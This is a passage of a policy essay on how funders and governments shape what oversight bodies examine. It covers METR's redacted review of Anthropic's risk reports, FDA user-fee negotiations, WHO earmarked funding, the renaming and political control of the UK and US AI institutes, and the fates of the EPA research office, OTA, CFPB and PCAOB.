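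The redactions also affect how strong METR's case appears. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further. He thinks METR's full case is stronger than the public one, which relies heavily on benchmark scores. He may be right, but the hidden evidence could also be harder to interpret than METR's conclusion suggests. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Outsiders can't tell which of these possibilities matters more.

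Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that Anthropic's redactions made the report harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. If that is true, publishing everything could worsen the problem METR was studying. But Anthropic decides which details are too dangerous to publish, and it would also benefit from hiding embarrassing ones.

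Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. METR's access probably narrowed that gap, but it left a wide one between METR and everybody else. Cotra (2026) had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so readers need to see the evidence and argue about it.

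Anthropic has let METR publish several disagreements with it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR still agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but only because of other evidence. In November, alongside the main assessment, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

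Anthropic had even more control over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published for METR in October. The company could redact any part of the review or veto all of it. It did neither, and METR says it made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and didn't alter any conclusion. This is encouraging, but published reviews are a poor sample for judging how a company uses a veto, because readers would never see a review it had blocked.

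## Does the source of money decide what gets examined?

The studies of auditors and rating agencies compared two answers to the same question, such as how much soot a chimney gave off. That method can't be used on questions that were never asked. Suppose an evaluator publishes ten accurate reports in a year. Eight are about cyberattacks, because a donor earmarked its grant for them, and none is about whether models leak private data. A second team could repeat the tests in all ten reports and get the same results without noticing the gap. Some readers might even assume that the models protect privacy because no report said otherwise.

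Evaluation and oversight bodies can't study everything, so leaving out a subject doesn't prove that a funder wanted it left out. Showing that money was the reason requires some idea of what the body would otherwise have studied. Researchers can check whether the agenda changed when the funding did, or compare spending with a measure of need, such as the number of deaths from each disease. Sometimes people inside an organisation explain why they dropped a subject. These kinds of evidence are all weaker than a repeated measurement, and some depend on a view about which subjects matter most.

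### Drug fees and deadlines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies can sell in the United States. Congress first let it charge companies for this work in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Fees covered 7% of the cost of drug review in 1993. By fiscal 2025 they covered 77%, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

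In that year a company paid $4.3 million to submit an application with clinical data, and about $404,000 a year for each product already approved. The money goes into a common pool, and a company owes the same amount whether the FDA approves its drug or rejects it, so the fee doesn't buy approval. However, the companies do help decide what the fees pay for.

The FDA's power to charge user fees expires every five years. Before Congress renews it, the agency and the industry's trade associations negotiate a "commitment letter", which sets out what the FDA will do with the money and how quickly. The current letter contains 42 goals for timely review and more than 250 other commitments, according to the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025). For new drugs, the FDA aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within 12 months of receiving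 them, and 90% of priority applications within eight months.

The law also limits what the fees can pay for. For about the first ten years, they paid only for work before approval, so companies' money helped the FDA review new drugs faster but didn't help it monitor what happened to the patients who took them. Congress allowed limited spending on the safety of drugs already on sale starting in fiscal 2003, and much more starting in fiscal 2008, after the painkiller Vioxx was found to raise the risk of heart attacks. The FDA still can't use the fees to review advertising for drugs already on sale, or for most of its checks on whether companies obey the rules after approval.

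Fees can also influence how the FDA spends public money. To stop Congress from replacing appropriations with fees, the law requires the FDA to spend a minimum amount of appropriated money on drug review. If the agency fell short, it couldn't spend any of the fees, so in a year with a tight budget it would have a strong reason to cut other work first, such as food inspection. It was in no danger of falling short in fiscal 2025, when the minimum was $288 million and it spent $399 million.

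### The next fee deal

The next letter will cover fiscal 2028 to 2032. The FDA and the industry needed 127 negotiating sessions to agree on it, as Orelli (2026) reported in *BIO 2026*. The law requires the FDA to talk to patient and consumer groups at least once a month during the negotiations. The seventh such meeting, on 20 May 2026, took place after the industry talks had closed and lasted half an hour, according to minutes from the FDA (2026).

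Patient groups had said the previous summer that they felt shut out (Eglovitch, 2025, *Industry and consumer groups call for improved review practices*). In April they made more specific complaints, which the FDA (2026) recorded in its minutes. They complained that the draft had no measures of public health, so nobody could use it to judge whether the fees were producing safer drugs. Several participants also objected that independent researchers couldn't attend the FDA's meetings with industry, even when the meetings were about drugs already on the market. The draft adds two of these meetings a year to discuss Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring drug safety.

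The FDA's slides for the 2025 meeting state that fee negotiations involve "no discussion of policy". The new letter makes this hard to accept. The Trump administration wanted more drug development in the United States, and the FDA at one point proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that first tested a drug on people abroad. By April, the companies that pay the fees had turned this penalty into a discount of about $2 million for early trials in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026).

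The FDA published the proposed letter in August and took comments until 16 October. It must send a final version to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). If Congress hasn't acted by 30 September 2027, the FDA loses its power to collect the fees, which provide about three-quarters of its drug review budget. This gives everyone involved a reason to accept the deal the industry has already agreed to.

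### Do the deadlines do harm?

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether the FDA's deadlines affected the quality of its decisions. They compared drugs the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They checked which later received the FDA's most serious safety warning or left the market.

The FDA found mistakes in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that summer. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of 88 drugs approved close to a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said the FDA's own records also lacked many.

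The corrected percentages come to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If problems had been equally common in both groups, about seven of the 88 drugs in the first group would have had them, so the finding depends on roughly six extra drugs. The result is still worrying, but reclassifying a few drugs could change it a lot. Difficult applications also tend to take longer, and some of those drugs might have been riskier no matter when the FDA approved them.

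It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from fees. Drug regulators in several countries approve far more drugs in December than in other months, and drugs approved just before such informal deadlines have had more serious side effects. Regulators did not negotiate the year-end deadline with companies, and Congress could set strict deadlines even for an agency funded entirely from taxes. The fees explain why the FDA has its particular deadlines and the staff to meet them, but rushing before a deadline seems to be a more general habit.

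Defenders of the fees reply that slow reviews also harm patients. In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, and companies got 70% of new medicines approved abroad first. The median review now takes 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones, and the US approves about 70% of new medicines before any other country, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The biotechnology trade association BIO (2026) credits the fees with largely ending the "drug lag".

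Reviews clearly became much faster, although an average and a median aren't quite comparable. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives averages of 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, approving it 14 months sooner saves nearly 1,200 people. A few dangerous drugs could be worth accepting in exchange for many useful ones, although the people harmed would probably disagree.

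Even critics don't want to abolish the fees straight away. The National Center for Health Research, a think tank that takes no money from drug companies, would prefer Congress to pay for all of the FDA's essential work, but it accepts in its *NCHR Written Comments on the Reauthorization of PDUFA* (2025) that the agency needs the money. The critics have a better argument about what the negotiators choose to measure. The industry pays for reviews and wants to know how long they take, and the FDA now publishes detailed figures on its speed. The letter could contain equally detailed goals for safety after approval if the people who cared most about safety had as much time with the negotiators as the industry does.

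An AI regulator funded by negotiated fees could easily end up in the same position. Developers might reasonably ask it to finish every pre-release evaluation within 30 days, a target that is easy to measure. They would have much less reason to ask it to study how people were using the model a year later.

### The World Health Organization's earmarked money

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, shows how voluntary money can shape an agenda over decades. Assessed contributions once provided most of its budget, but by 2020–21 they provided only about 16%. Nearly all the rest came from voluntary contributions by governments, foundations and other donors. Donors had tied 88% of the voluntary money to specific purposes, and WHO had full discretion over only about 4% of it.

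Every two years WHO's member states approve a budget for all of its programmes, but their approval doesn't supply most of the money, so managers have to find donors for the approved work. A programme that donors like can soon raise its full budget, while another with the same approval never does.

WHO's work on noncommunicable diseases, such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes, has repeatedly been short of money. Its routine preparation for emergencies has too, although donors often give generously once an outbreak has started. Polio work has been far better funded and has long been one of WHO's largest programmes. The Gates Foundation, one of WHO's biggest donors, has given mostly to that programme.

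In 2008 David Stuckler and colleagues compared WHO's 2006–07 budget with the causes of illness and death worldwide. Infectious diseases received 87% of the money, noncommunicable diseases 12%, and injuries and violence less than 1%. Noncommunicable diseases already caused more than half of all deaths. Infectious diseases received a larger share of voluntary contributions than of assessed contributions. This comparison is the most useful part of the study because both kinds of money funded the same organisation.

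However, a sensible organisation might spend much more on a vaccination campaign than on a tobacco treaty, even if tobacco killed more people. The campaign needs vaccines, refrigerators and thousands of workers, while the treaty mostly needs lawyers and meetings. The donors can also point to a real success, since cases of wild polio have fallen by more than 99% since 1988. The evidence that WHO would save more lives by choosing for itself is therefore weaker than the very strong evidence that earmarking decides what it works on.

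WHO's members have tried to regain some control. In 2022 they agreed to raise assessed contributions in steps to half of the 2022–23 core budget by 2030–31 at the latest. They approved a 20% increase for 2024–25 and another for 2026–27.

The US withdrawal has undone some of this. President Trump ordered it in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The US had owed 22% of assessed contributions. If the other members pay the latest 20% increase but don't cover the American share, assessed contributions will total about 94% of what they were before the increase. WHO cut its planned core budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion.

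The US had also given a lot of voluntary money, and earmarking made the loss fall very unevenly. The Associated Press reported in early 2025 that WHO's European office relied on American money for more than 80% of its emergency preparedness work. Managers can spread the cuts over many programmes when a large donor of unrestricted money leaves, but losing earmarked money first hurts the subjects the donor favoured, whether or not they were the least important.

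The UN's scientific panel on AI could face the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since its founding resolution allows earmarked gifts. If one government paid for a brief on AI in schools and nobody paid for one on loss of control, the panel could produce an excellent brief on schools but lack the money to start the other. Its members' freedom to reach their own conclusions would do little to solve that problem.

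### Governments that change the subject

Ministers, like private donors, have preferences about what the bodies they fund should examine. The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with a plan that included societal impacts as well as dangerous capabilities, safeguards and loss of control. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would set up a team on criminal misuse with the interior ministry.

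Defenders said this was a logical step because security had always been central to the institute, while critics thought ministers were neglecting discrimination to please the United States. Improve the News' *UK* summarises both views. Three days earlier, the UK had joined the US in refusing to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris. That timing fits the critics' explanation but doesn't prove it, and Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't change.

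The change was also narrower than the new name might suggest. The government specifically ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech, but the institute has continued to study some other effects on society, including how well AI can change people's political opinions. Other researchers can study bias in publicly available models, but few can test a model before its release, as the institute does.

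The same ministry continued to fund the institute, so the change in agenda did not come from a new funder. The case shows how much a funder can change a body's agenda without changing its budget when it also has authority over that body.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is a much larger example. Its Office of Research and Development had studied pollution and health since the 1970s, somewhat separately from the officials who write the agency's rules. In January 2025, the new administration began shutting down the office's projects that touched on climate change or environmental justice, which concerns pollution in poor and minority communities. Thomas Luben, an air quality researcher who had worked at the agency for 18 years, lost his job for objecting, according to SEJ's *An EPA Researcher Details the Agency’s Assault on Science* (2026).

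Later that year the EPA replaced the whole office with a new unit inside the office of the Administrator, a political appointee who heads the agency. In June 2026 an EPA official said the administration's priorities influence the agency's research (Graham, 2026, *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*). Democrats criticised the new unit at a congressional hearing that week. The administration sent one witness, Maureen Gwinn, the unit's deputy head for science (Bogardus, 2026, *Democrats use hearing to slam new EPA science office*). In September the EPA took down its main web page on climate change research (EDGI, 2026, *EPA’s Website on Climate Change Research Goes Dark*).

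The EPA's leaders say its science is in good health. In an interview described in *Science Is 'Alive and Well' at This Trump Admin Agency* (Arcand, 2026), one of them pointed to research on microplastics and on PFAS, a group of very long-lasting industrial chemicals. The conservative outlet that published the interview was sympathetic, but both are serious subjects. The EPA also moved scientists to work on a backlog of new chemicals awaiting review. Companies want those reviews to go faster, much as drug companies want faster drug reviews, so an agency may give speed a high priority even if it doesn't depend on fees.

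Control seems to have mattered more than money here. Congress had already funded the EPA for fiscal 2025 at roughly the previous year's level when the administration stopped the climate projects. The executive branch, not Congress, made most of the choices about which research to do.

The agenda may now change again. *A New Top Priority for House Democrats?* (Curwood and Doering, 2026) reports that Democrats won the midterm elections in November and that Representative Zoe Lofgren said the House science committee would take up the EPA and climate science in January 2027. A committee can hold hearings and request documents fairly quickly, but it can't recover two years of measurements that nobody took, or easily persuade scientists who have found other jobs to return.

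### What AI evaluations leave out

The broadest evidence on AI comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation. Its paper *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources published afterwards. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources, and developers produced or helped produce the other 37.

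The researchers checked each source for evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or screen harmful material. They scored each subject from 0, if the source didn't mention an evaluation, to 3, if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the result properly.

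Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and outside evaluations scored 2.64. Some of this gap comes from how the researchers collected sources. They took every developer's report they could find and gave a zero for each subject a report left out. But they found outside papers by searching for each subject, so a paper on bias was almost certain to say something detailed about bias. Also, the scores measure only how fully a source describes its evaluation, not how good the evaluation was.

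Developers' average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.0 in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Their reporting on bias also declined, although it recovered in that last quarter. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned the people who label data and screen content, and outsiders hardly covered them either.

| Subject | Developers' reports | What limits outside evaluators |
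|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | The most consistent coverage | Very little |
| Bias | Less detail than a few years ago | Little, for models they can use |
| Environmental costs | A sharp fall since 2023 | They need the developer's figures on energy and computing |
| Privacy | Very little | Reliable methods are scarce |
| Data and moderation work | Almost nothing | They don't know who did the work or on what terms |

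Reuel and colleagues compared companies, universities, nonprofits and governments, but they didn't record who paid for each evaluation, so we can't tell directly from their survey how much of this is due to funding. Universities and nonprofits reported more about the environmental impact of their own models than companies did. This could be because their incentives were different, or because they had fewer secrets to protect.

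If a donor offered $1 million for research on each neglected subject, the money would probably buy a lot on bias, because outsiders already have usable methods and can test any model that is open to the public. On privacy, much of it would have to go toward developing better tests. Research on data and moderation work might yield very little, because even a skilled, well-funded team couldn't find out how many people a developer had hired in Kenya, or what it paid them, unless someone told them.

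Environmental costs are the clearest case of developers choosing not to report something. Companies know how much computing they use, and several used to report it. Secrecy about data centre locations doesn't explain why reporting later collapsed. One interviewee said that some operators won't reveal where their buildings are, which makes emissions harder to calculate, but this was also a problem in 2022.

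Ten anonymous interviews with developers' staff suggest some reasons for the pattern in the reports. One person said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies didn't want to look bad. Sensitive content gets more attention because an offensive answer can embarrass a company within hours. Ten people can't represent the whole industry, but their explanations fit the pattern quite well.

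A lack of money and staff was sometimes the problem too. An interviewee from a nonprofit said the organization didn't have enough researchers to evaluate social impacts. Money also affects which models outsiders examine. Outsiders mostly study American models, followed by Chinese ones, probably because these are the most popular. A model that serves a few million speakers of a less common language may get no outside scrutiny.

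The researchers also looked at reports from the UK institute, METR and Apollo Research, but left them out because the reports covered other subjects, such as biological weapons. As a result, some of the best-known outside evaluators contribute very little to the seven subjects in the survey. Their donors and ministers mostly want to know about catastrophes and security, which may well deserve more attention than the energy use of a data centre. But specialists in dangerous capabilities would probably choose those subjects anyway, and donors support them partly for that reason, so it is very hard to tell whether funding drew the evaluators to these subjects or their existing interest attracted the funding.

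### What each kind of payer tends to favour

| Who pays | What tends to get attention | What tends to lose out | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, through negotiated fees | Fast and predictable reviews | Safety after approval | Strong on priorities, moderate on harm |
| States and donors, through earmarked gifts | Subjects that donors already care about | Chronic disease and routine preparation | Strong on priorities, weaker on harm |
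| Governments, through appropriations | The current government's priorities | Bias at the UK institute, climate change at the EPA | Strong that ministers can change the agenda, weak that funding is how they do it |
| Developers evaluating their own models | Risks to sales and reputation | Environmental costs and working conditions | Moderate, from reports and ten interviews |
| Philanthropists funding AI evaluators | Catastrophic risks | Everyday social effects | Weak, because nobody has separated donors' choices from researchers' |

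In most of these cases, the influence on the agenda is fairly open. The FDA publishes its commitment letter, WHO's donors state what their gifts are for, and the UK government announced which subjects its institute would drop. This openness makes the influence easier to establish than a biased finding, once someone looks for it. It is harder to show that the money would have been better spent on the neglected subjects.

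Having several payers should help, because one may pay for what another ignores. It helps less when the same few funders support many of the evaluators, as they do in AI, or when every payer responds to the same pressure. A company and a government with quite different sources of money moved away from the subject of bias in the same year. The UK government told its institute to stop focusing on bias, and seven months later an employee of one developer told Reuel and colleagues that, in the current political climate, bias was "something we downplay".

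## Which bodies survive a change of government?

The EPA and the UK's AISI both stayed open while politicians changed what they studied, so counting closures would miss much of what a new government can do. A body may close, or it may stay open while politicians choose its leaders, its subjects and what it publishes. It may also keep its judgment intact, meaning it keeps publishing conclusions the government dislikes without losing its funding or its leader for doing so.

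Outsiders can't easily tell whether a body's judgment is intact. If it publishes nothing unwelcome for two years, officials may have frightened it, or it may have found nothing unwelcome. The best sign is that the body publishes an unwelcome finding and survives. In 2025, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, ruled several times that the Trump administration had illegally withheld money Congress had appropriated. House Republicans then proposed cutting the GAO's budget by about half, to $415 million, but Congress gave it about $812 million for fiscal 2026, the same as the year before.

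### The US AI centre from 2023 to 2026

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House economic staff. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. Kelly left in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump took office.

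In June 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its budget and went on testing models. That September, its evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek found them less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may be correct, but because it suited the administration, it doesn't show whether the centre could publish something unwelcome.

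Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026, and the administration fired him within days. *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, an article by 张 on a Chinese financial news site, repeats a Washington Post account in which unnamed sources said Burns was fired because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in conflict. An agency has good reasons to keep a developer's recent employee away from tests of that developer's models, but it can usually address them by recusing the person from those tests. If the account is right, the administration objected to Anthropic itself rather than to a conflict of interest.

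The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, which left the centre without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Nobody gave a reason, according to Collins (2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). Arvind Raman took over (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*). Raman also runs NIST and still held both jobs in November.

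During the same months, the White House and the Commerce Department made some of their most important AI decisions with little involvement from the centre. In June the department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. 张 writes that the centre was not central to this, although judging the risks of such models is its main job. In July a White House order called Gold Eagle set up a clearing house for information about software vulnerabilities. The order named many federal agencies, but CNBC noted that the centre was not among them.

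The centre had also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. Members of Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. By October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which includes the President's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

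Two anonymous accounts from the autumn describe closer ties to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Information cited a White House official. A senior Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre, which would have been around the time of Burns's dismissal.

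In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. The two stories may describe the same arrangement, but they differ on how formal it is. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

### Would being closer to the President help?

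The White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the move was meant to bring the centre's leaders closer to the people who make decisions about AI. This is a serious argument, because CAISSI plays a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before release, and a warning is of little use if it arrives after officials have decided to let a company proceed. The events of June and July suggest that the centre was easy to ignore when it was at a distance from the White House.

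ABC News reports that some people expect the arrangement to give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Kratsios already wanted more resources for the centre, and he would have a stronger reason to fight for its budget if he helped to run it.

The critics quoted in the same article worry that the centre might soften or withhold its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Nobody has produced an example of a finding that the White House changed, but outsiders have no way to look for one because the centre publishes nothing. If the centre sent the President an alarming evaluation, the public might never know whether he had read it, ignored it or asked for a milder version.

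On the public evidence, the centre has survived under political control. Its funding did not cause that control, since its budget stayed flat under both Biden and Trump while its director, name and publishing practices all changed.

Britain's AI Safety Institute also began in November 2023 and also went through a change of governing party, when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. The new government soon dropped £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had promised, but it kept the institute and later gave it a new name and a narrower agenda. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in late 2024 that he would make the institute an arm's-length body, with more distance from ministers, but it is still a unit of the ministry. No law protected either institute, but both survived, probably because the incoming politicians could find a use for them.

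### How Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment

The best-known closure of a technical advisory body, that of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), happened without a change of president. Congress created the OTA in 1972 to advise its members on science and technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, approved its studies and appointed its director. Over 23 years the OTA published about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence.

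In November 1994 the Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in 40 years. They had promised to shrink the government and wanted to begin with Congress itself. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year, roughly $47 million at today's prices, and employed around 200 people. Its critics said its studies took too long and repeated work that other agencies could do. Some conservatives also remembered its sceptical reports in the 1980s on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space.

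The Office of Technology Assessment got its funding from a single line in the annual bill that pays for Congress. Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, persuaded the House to keep a smaller version of the office, but the Senate didn't agree, and the final bill for fiscal 1996 provided only a few million dollars to shut it down. The office closed on 29 September 1995.

Congress never repealed the Technology Assessment Act, so the Office of Technology Assessment still exists in law, with duties and a design for a board but no staff. Congress could cut the office's funding just by changing a spending bill it had to pass anyway, whereas repeal would have needed a separate bill and probably a debate about whether Congress should have scientific advice at all.

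A body funded by annual appropriation needs the support of both chambers every year, so its opponents can close it by winning once in either chamber. A closed body is hard to reopen because both chambers must again agree to fund it. In 2019 a House committee proposed $6 million to restart the OTA under its old statute, but the Senate did not agree and the office stayed closed. That year the GAO, which already did some technology assessments, set up a larger science and technology team.

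It's less clear that Congress closed the OTA because of the office's findings. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that the OTA had deliberately become neutral because it served committees with opposing views and couldn't risk offending either side. Neutrality kept the office open for two decades, but it may also have left few members of Congress who felt strongly enough to save it when money was short. The NIST-funded partnership for small manufacturers has sites around the country, while the OTA had nothing comparable to show voters.

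The President had no power over the OTA's director, and nobody replaced its leaders with loyalists, so its judgment stayed independent until it closed. The US AI centre, by contrast, has stayed open but lost much of its independence.

### The consumer bureau that had to ask for its money

Congress tried to avoid the OTA's problem when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, after the financial crisis. The bureau polices mortgages, credit cards and other loans. Its money comes from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, which earns interest on the bonds it holds. The director decides how much is "reasonably necessary", up to a legal cap, and the Fed transfers it without an annual vote by any committee.

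Lenders who disliked the bureau's rules argued that this was unconstitutional, because the Constitution lets the government spend money only under an appropriation made by law. The Supreme Court rejected the argument 7–2 in May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas, one of the Court's most conservative members, wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that authorises spending from a named source for stated purposes. Congress can therefore fund a body indefinitely.

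A later Congress can also lower the cap. It was originally 12% of the Fed's operating expenses in 2009, adjusted for inflation. In 2025, Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee tried to lower it to zero through a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate's parliamentarian, who interprets its rules, objected under a rule that keeps provisions out of such bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental. The final law, which Trump signed on 4 July 2025, set the cap at 6.5%, which lowered that year's maximum from about $823 million to about $446 million.

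Funding an agency outside annual appropriations can make it easier to cut. Ordinary spending bills usually need 60 votes in the Senate, so a minority party can protect an agency it likes. Reconciliation bills need only a simple majority. They can't change annual appropriations, but they can change permanent funding like the CFPB's, which doesn't depend on a yearly vote. The bureau's opponents were therefore able to cut its funding without minority support once they had a majority.

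The more serious threat came from the bureau's own head. In February 2025 Trump made his budget director, Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director. Vought told the staff to stop nearly all their work, and told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter because it had about $712 million in hand. In April the bureau tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 employees. The law let the director decide how much money to request, and Congress doubtless expected directors who wanted the bureau to function.

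The administration then found a legal reason to request no money for the bureau. By statute, the bureau's money comes from the Fed's "combined earnings", which the Justice Department interpreted in November 2025 as profit rather than income. The Fed made no profit in 2024. It took in about $159 billion in interest and paid out about $227 billion, mostly to banks that keep money with it, and its loss for the year was about $78 billion. If "earnings" meant income, the Fed would have had far more than the bureau could need.

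A federal judge in Washington rejected that reading on 30 December, and in January 2026 Vought asked the Fed for $145 million. In September, a court in Oregon ruled similarly in a case brought by a coalition of state attorneys general. It held that the acting director must request the necessary funding and that Vought's refusal had violated the separation of powers, according to *Attorney General Brown Announces Win in CFPB Funding Lawsuit*, from the Office of the Attorney General of Maryland. Maryland was a party to the case, but *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) describes the ruling in much the same way and mentions two similar decisions by other judges. The administration can still appeal. Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory* says the policy, now suspended, almost shut the bureau in 2025.

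Courts also delayed the dismissals. Berry (2026) reported in *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* that in June 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington blocked the administration from firing nearly two-thirds of the workforce. Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* describes a more limited ruling, in which the court declined to immediately approve layoffs of about half the remaining staff and sent the plan to a trial judge. In July that judge approved an agreement between the bureau and its union to postpone mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*).

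The agreement gives senators who want to save the staff a reason to delay the appointment of their boss. Vought's term ended on 1 August, and Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, became acting director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*). The President's nominee for the permanent job is Brian Johnson, an executive at the bank Capital One who was the bureau's deputy director in Trump's first term. The Senate Banking Committee approved him 13 to 11 on 17 September, over Democrats' objections that he was too close to the industry. Johnson would decide whether to pursue the layoffs (Reuters, 2026, *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog*). The full Senate had not voted by early December, when business groups were urging it to confirm him (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026, *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson*).

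The bureau is therefore open, but that does little to help a borrower with a complaint if nobody acts on it. Sweet (2026), in *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson*, called it largely inoperable under Vought and said that much of its recent activity was aimed at undoing its earlier work. Its separate funding allowed time for lawsuits that may yet save it. An agency that lost its appropriation would have had a much weaker case, since a court can't normally order Congress to provide one.

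### The audit regulator and its levy

Enron's collapse led Congress to create the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. It inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can punish them for poor work. It is a private nonprofit corporation funded mostly by a levy on listed companies and brokers. Of the bodies compared here, it is the closest to what supporters of an AI levy want.

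But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets, approves the board's budget and appoints its five members. Congress originally allowed the SEC to remove a member only for good cause. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*, because the SEC's own commissioners were also protected from removal, which left the President unable to control the board. The board and its levy survived the ruling, but the SEC could then dismiss members at will.

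New SEC chairs have used this power under presidents of both parties. The SEC replaced the whole board at the end of 2017, during Trump's first term. It removed that board's chairman, William Duhnke, in June 2021, after Biden took office, and invited applications for every seat. In July 2025, during Trump's second term, the chair, Erica Williams, left at the SEC's request, and the SEC again advertised all five seats. Members have five-year terms, but in practice their departures have depended more on changes of president than on when their terms end.

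House Republicans also tried to abolish the board in 2025. Their version of that summer's reconciliation bill would have moved the board's duties into the SEC and ended the levy. The Senate parliamentarian objected, as she did to the plan to cut the CFPB's cap to zero, and the Senate dropped the idea. The board survived because of a procedural rule about budget bills, which wouldn't stop an ordinary bill with 60 votes in the Senate.

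The SEC could shrink the board without an act of Congress. It approved a board budget of about $362 million for 2026, down from about $400 million in 2025, and cut the chair's pay by roughly half. In August 2025 the board, under an acting chair, postponed for a year a major new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work. In January 2026 the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis, a former partner at the large audit firm EY, as chairman and appointed three other new members.

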